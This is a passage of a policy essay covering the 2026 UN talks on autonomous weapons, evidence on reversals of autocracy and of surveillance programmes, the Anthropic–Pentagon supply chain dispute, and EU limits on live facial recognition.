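The review conference had to decide what to do with the report, and ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. The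 UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had decided it was enough to talk for a 14th year.

### Who blocked what

Most accounts blame Russia, and the evidence supports them on procedure. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia objected on the first day to letting observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The conference could not adopt an agenda until the dispute was over. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) records that Russia had used the same objection in 2024. A United Nations transcript shows that Russia gave warning at a preparatory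 meeting in September, when its delegate complained of "far-fetched" accusations by observers.

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The United States also proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding text.

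On the last day, a diplomat quoted in Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) said only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. The diplomat did not name it, and states could agree to open negotiations without agreeing that they should produce binding law. Without Russia, the conference might have accepted the word "negotiate", but the American position suggests that states would still not have decided whether the result should be legally binding.

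Accounts of the other powers' positions conflict. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* and RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which both summarise the Guardian, list Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea as opposed to a new binding law. They also say that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, which can't be true of all those states if the list is right. A UN transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, helps explain the conflict. In September, France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, and Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument", but neither insisted on a binding one.

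It seems safer to call China's position on a protocol undecided than to count it among the states open to one, as the same two summaries do. China abstained in the October vote, and in September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

### The arguments behind the positions

Russia says that existing law covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for preventive bans. It also claims that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. In Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin explains that Moscow also fears new rules would cover automated systems it already has. This is a real difficulty, since even the ICRC's definition covers ship defences, but it is a reason to write exceptions into a treaty rather than reject one.

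The United States prefers testing, legal reviews and voluntary exchanges between governments. Its delegates argued in September that experts still had to work out when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. This is a fair point about weapons whose software can change within a day, but it fits less well with the Pentagon's haste to adopt AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026).

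Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted it finished within a year. Austria argued that more discussion would not settle any question the experts had left open. Around 100 states backed binding rules, according to Khaama Press. The most serious reply came from Singapore, which argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

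The landmine treaty is a partial answer to Singapore. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Casualties have since risen, as armies and rebels laid new mines in Myanmar, Ukraine and elsewhere. A treaty without the major powers can therefore reduce trade in a weapon, but it is unlikely to restrain those powers in a war with each other.

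The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict all others. Before the conference, it told the expert group that the group's draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for binding negotiations. It later said states had missed an opportunity at the conference.

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, goes further. The journalist Daniel Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* that it asked the conference for a binding agreement and for a moratorium on developing these weapons until there is one. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, the Holy See argues that machines calculate but moral judgement requires a conscience, so nobody should leave an irreversible decision such as killing to a machine, even one that follows the laws of war. It also argues that human supervision is not real control if the pace of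 operations leaves no time to refuse. This second argument doesn't depend on religious belief, and it applies equally to decision-support systems such as Maven, which the Geneva talks do not cover.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have also begun to talk to each other about it. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. During the Geneva conference, the United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

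A dialogue does not limit any weapons, but a channel for handling incidents could help in a border clash between drones if someone answers in time. It might also make a later agreement easier, since two governments can settle terms that 128 governments cannot. The American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963, a few weeks before they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. However, they could detect each other's tests from a distance, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing can yet check the software in the other's drones.

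### What delay costs

In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Banning blinding lasers early cost almost nothing. States can still ban a weapon long after it becomes entrenched, as they did with chemical weapons, but this is expensive. The United States took 33 years and spent around $40 billion to destroy about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, or some $1.4 million a tonne.

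Bombing from the air shows that the chance to ban a weapon can also pass. Few armies had any use for dropping explosives from balloons in 1899, when a peace conference in The Hague banned it for five years. When governments tried to renew the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes looked more promising, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. States later agreed on rules about what bombers may attack, but they never agreed to ban bombing from the air.

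How much a two-year delay matters depends on how fast the chance of agreement is falling. Suppose states have a 10% chance of agreeing on a treaty this year. If that annual chance shrinks by a tenth each year, they have about a 64% chance of ever agreeing, and a two-year delay reduces it to 56%. If the annual chance instead halves each year, the chance of ever agreeing is only about 19%, and the same delay reduces it to 5%.

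A general ban on autonomy probably resembles the second case, because Ukraine has shown how useful guidance software is. A limit on small weapons that find and attack people without supervision looks more like the first, because armies do not yet depend on them. According to Swissinfo, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm before the conference that anyone had used such weapons. The strike on Zaporizhzhia suggests that this will soon change.

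States that want a treaty could negotiate one without waiting for 2028, either through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Panama pointed to another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy of the 128 members supported negotiations in September, five more than a majority requires. Russia could still try to block the result at such a conference, and any treaty made elsewhere would bind only the countries that joined it.

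## Surveillance and autocratic rule that have been reversed

A weapons treaty does little for people under surveillance by their own government, who depend mostly on domestic institutions for protection. The best evidence against predictions of permanent tyranny is that many countries have turned back from autocracy, and some governments have closed or curbed long-running surveillance programmes. In nearly all these cases, though, people outside the government's control could still act, and AI surveillance might prevent that.

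### How often countries turn back

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country's elections, press and political freedoms, and combines their answers into a score between 0 and 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to identify what it calls democratic turnarounds. A turnaround is a fall of at least 0.10 followed by a rise of at least 0.10 that begins no more than five years after the fall ends. It is a U-turn if the final score is within 0.10 of the original.

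One study found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of the 204 slides towards autocracy that had finished by then. From the mid-1990s on, the share was 70% (32 of 46). In 93% of turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as before or more so. A later count by Nord (2025), which runs to 2023, gives 102 turnarounds in 198 slides, or 52%.

The 70% figure is probably too high. It leaves out 40 slides that were still under way at the end of 2022, and a slide that reverses quickly is more likely to have finished by then than one that lasts longer. If none of the 40 reversed, 32 of the 86 slides since the mid-1990s, or 37%, would have reversed.

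Many of these countries were also never democracies. For those that were, V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, counts 99 slides away from democracy between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, but 46% of the 99 ended in a U-turn back toward democracy after the breakdown. Successful countries typically halted the slide within four to six years, or about one election cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country regained its earlier level of democracy after a slide of more than ten years, and the brief calls reversal after that point "close to impossible".

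Old autocracies do end. Argentina's last military dictatorship fell in 1983, but Nord and colleagues do not count it as a turnaround because six years separated the fall in its democracy score from the rise. They also exclude Chile, which became a democracy again after 17 years under Augusto Pinochet. In *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, Chong and Gradstein find that autocracies seem to last longer than democracies, but that most of this difference disappears once they account for the historical mix of regimes.

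### Whether the recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used the same data and reached a much bleaker conclusion. They looked only at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and asked whether each kept its new level of democracy for five years. Most did before 1994, but nearly 90% have failed since then, though the article's totals do not quite match its percentages. Only two recent recoveries, Mali and Malawi, passed the test, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

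Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) points out that the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nord and colleagues compare a country's score before the slide with its score when the recovery ends, whereas Bianchi and colleagues look at what happens after that. The studies also use different thresholds, so a drop of 0.06 after a recovery fails Bianchi and colleagues' test but is not a new slide by Nord and colleagues' definition.

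Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail. Loyalists of the old government keep their posts, especially in the courts. Foreign democracies give less money and apply less pressure than they did in the 1990s. And new leaders often like the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed on invented treason charges, won the 2021 election on a promise of democratic rule. His government later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime.

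Somer and McCoy (2026) report in *Alarm or Caution?* that of 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990, only four have reversed the decline. Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* reports that 44 countries became more autocratic in 2025 and 18 became less so.

But a failed recovery, though bad for democracy, isn't evidence that autocracy is permanent. If autocracies ended at a rate of 5% a year and democracies at 10%, a country would be democratic about a third of the time over the long run, and neither system would be permanent. Repeated returns to autocracy should still worry people who fear lock-in. If AI gave each new spell of autocracy a 5% chance of becoming permanent, a country that kept falling back would have a better than even chance of being permanently autocratic by its 14th spell.

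### Poland and Hungary

Poland shows that a party's hold on institutions can outlast its defeat in an election. The Law and Justice party took control of public broadcasting after 2015 and packed the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws. It lost power in 2023 to a coalition led by Donald Tusk. V-Dem counts this as a breakdown averted, since Poland was still a democracy. Yet the Tribunal and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, have obstructed Tusk's reforms. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency in June 2025, and Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto.

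The old government had also used spyware called Pegasus, which can read everything on a phone. In 2024 Tusk's justice minister said the authorities had used it against almost 600 people between 2017 and 2022. One target ran the opposition's campaign in the 2019 election, which the opposition lost before winning the next one. Parliament set up a committee to investigate, but the Constitutional Tribunal ruled it unconstitutional.

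Hungary is a harder test of V-Dem's ten-year limit. Viktor Orbán had governed since 2010, and V-Dem had classed the country as an autocracy since 2018. In April 2026 he lost an election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats. That majority lets Magyar change the constitution, which Tusk cannot do. It would also let him keep whatever powers he finds useful, as Hichilema did. The critics' five-year test will not be over until the next decade.

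### Files, letters and telephone records

Elections can remove a government without removing its surveillance, so it helps to look at cases in which the surveillance itself ended.

By December 1989 East Germany's ruling party had lost control of the streets, and smoke from Stasi buildings suggested that officers were burning their files. On 4 December citizens in Erfurt occupied the local Stasi office to stop them. People in other cities did the same, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd entered the Berlin headquarters. The government dissolved the Stasi within months. Its foreign intelligence branch got permission to destroy most of its records, but about 111 kilometres of files survived, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper. Since 1992 people have been able to read their Stasi files.

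The archive was hard to destroy or carry away because it was so bulky. If it were all typed pages, it would contain very roughly a billion sheets, and their text would fit on one or two ordinary hard drives today. An officer could copy that text in a day and take it home, or erase it before anyone arrived.

In the United States, reform followed the exposure of domestic spying. Activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A Senate committee under Frank Church then found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide. Church said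 on television in 1975 that the NSA's technology could make tyranny total in America, and called this "the abyss from which there is no return".

Congress set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it created a special court that had to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States. These reforms held for more than 20 years. But after the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone, and in 2006 the special court secretly approved the practice.

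The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected phone records in bulk, showing who had called whom, when, and for how long. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order proving that it did. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. The law was about to expire, so its supporters needed a new vote to keep any of it, and in June Congress ended bulk collection.

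Under the replacement, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those linked to a suspect. It still received 151 million records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, although it had only about 40 targets each year. The agency then discovered that it had no legal right to some of the data, deleted everything it had collected under the new system, and stopped using it. The authority lapsed in 2020. A larger programme survived, in which the NSA collects foreigners' messages from American companies, including those to and from Americans. Government agencies can also buy data such as phone locations from commercial brokers.

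### Powers that outlive the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs offered a general explanation for this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that governments gain powers in wars and depressions and afterwards give up only some of them, so each crisis leaves the state larger than it would otherwise have been. For example, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in 1933 under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy. In Higgs's account, such powers last because the officials and companies that benefit from them defend them, courts set precedents by approving them, and the public gets used to them.

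Suppose a government gains ten new powers in each crisis and then gives back seven. After five crises it has 15 more powers than it started with, even though returning 35 might look like an impressive record of reform.

Higgs's argument fits the NSA fairly well and the Stasi badly, since a state that collapses can lose its entire secret police. It also doesn't show that any particular power is impossible to remove. The NSA did eventually end its telephone programme, though only after almost two decades, when it had proved expensive and not very useful. Weapons treaties followed a similar pattern, with armies most readily giving up the weapons they valued least. AI that could find patterns in billions of call records would make such a programme more valuable to those who run it, and they would presumably fight harder to keep it.

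### Anthropic, the Pentagon and OpenAI

In 2026 a contract dispute tested whether a company can impose limits on surveillance that the law does not. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

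Negotiations failed. In February Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in March the government declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. This designation goes much further than ending a contract. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that it lets the government forbid its contractors to use the company's products.

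OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which one of its employees defended in a personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The essay says the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, including through data it buys. It also says that OpenAI can build its own safeguards into the system and place its engineers on site, and that for now it will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. However, the excerpts OpenAI first published allowed all lawful uses, and limited autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, a kind of limit that disappears if the Pentagon changes its policy.

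The essay argues that the real test will be the safeguards rather than the contract. It calls the possibility that the government would label Anthropic a supply chain risk "terrible". It also plays down the weapons clause, because drones need onboard software to escape jamming and so were unlikely to be flown by a large model in a distant data centre.

Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one of them unlawful. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

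ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority reasoned, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse a task the military considered authorised and necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

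In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government answers that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

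Each side has a reasonable point about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army needs to know its tools will work in a war. But a company that declines to sell a service isn't taking command of the army, since the army can buy from another company. It is also unclear how much protection "all lawful purposes" offers, because American law lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

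Whoever wins in court, company terms are a poor substitute for law. If five suppliers each had an independent 70% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance, the chance that all five refused would be 17%, and a government needs just one to agree. Terms can also change with a company's management or finances, and outsiders can't check whether anyone obeys them in classified work. They may still be useful as a warning, because the public learned from the dispute what the Pentagon did not want to rule out.

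The ruling also makes it harder to adopt a proposed safeguard, AI models that refuse illegal orders. Such models could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers gave South Korea in 2024, but a company that voluntarily builds in these refusals now risks losing its government business. If Congress required the same refusals from every supplier, the Pentagon could no longer treat them as one company's interference.

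### Live facial recognition in Europe

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

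Even then, a country must first pass its own law to allow it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

The Act has large gaps. It does not cover military or national security uses, and it treats searches of recorded footage much more leniently than live ones. A government that stores footage and searches it later can learn who attended a demonstration almost as easily as it could with a live search. A judge's approval also protects people only where judges are independent.

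Hungary tested these limits within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify participants, although attending was only a minor offence. Critics said this broke the AI Act, though whether it did depended partly on how quickly police compared the pictures. In June more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest despite the ban, and the police announced that they would not fine participants. The size of the crowd seems to have protected participants more than the regulation did, at least in the short run.

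### Whom surveillance would have to silence first

Each of these recoveries depended on people whom AI could make easier to find or unnecessary to employ, so the cases do not show that institutions will always recover. In the United States, courts, legislators and voters were mainly responsible for the recovery, but they could not act against secret programmes until a burglar, a reporter or a contractor had exposed them. A government trying to protect such a programme would therefore gain most from identifying journalists' sources. This fits V-Dem's finding that leaders who dismantle democracy usually attack the media and civil society first. Where everyone already knows about the repression, as in East Germany, recovery depends more on whether officials are willing to use force.

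Automation can prevent leaks even if nobody spies on journalists. Suppose 1,000 analysts know that a programme is illegal, and each has a 0.5% chance of telling a reporter in a given year. The chance that at least one does is more than 99%. If AI does the analysis and only 20 administrators know, the chance falls to about 10%.

An AI system might not even recognise the abuse. The OpenAI employee imagines the leaders of a tax authority staffed by AI agents ordering audits of their political enemies. Each agent sees only one taxpayer's accounts and has no way to know why its superiors picked that person. A human tax inspector may work out the reason from reading the news at home.

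Somebody who could see all the audits together would quickly notice if they targeted opposition donors. If the authority normally audits 1% of taxpayers each year, about 20 out of 2,000 opposition donors should be audited in a year. If 200 were, chance would not be a believable explanation. Inspectors could make this comparison every month and occasionally test whether the system refuses a plainly illegal order. Both checks require access to the records and a legal right to publish the results.

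Published figures have helped before. The NSA had to report how many telephone records it obtained, so the public could see that the number more than tripled in one year. Expiry dates also helped, because supporters of the programme had to win a vote to keep it. V-Dem's figures suggest that people have about one election cycle to respond once a slide towards autocracy begins, and by then a government may already be trying to replace the judges and election officials who could stop it. Inspectors should be given access before then. If a later government takes that access away, people can recognise the warning without knowing anything about the software.
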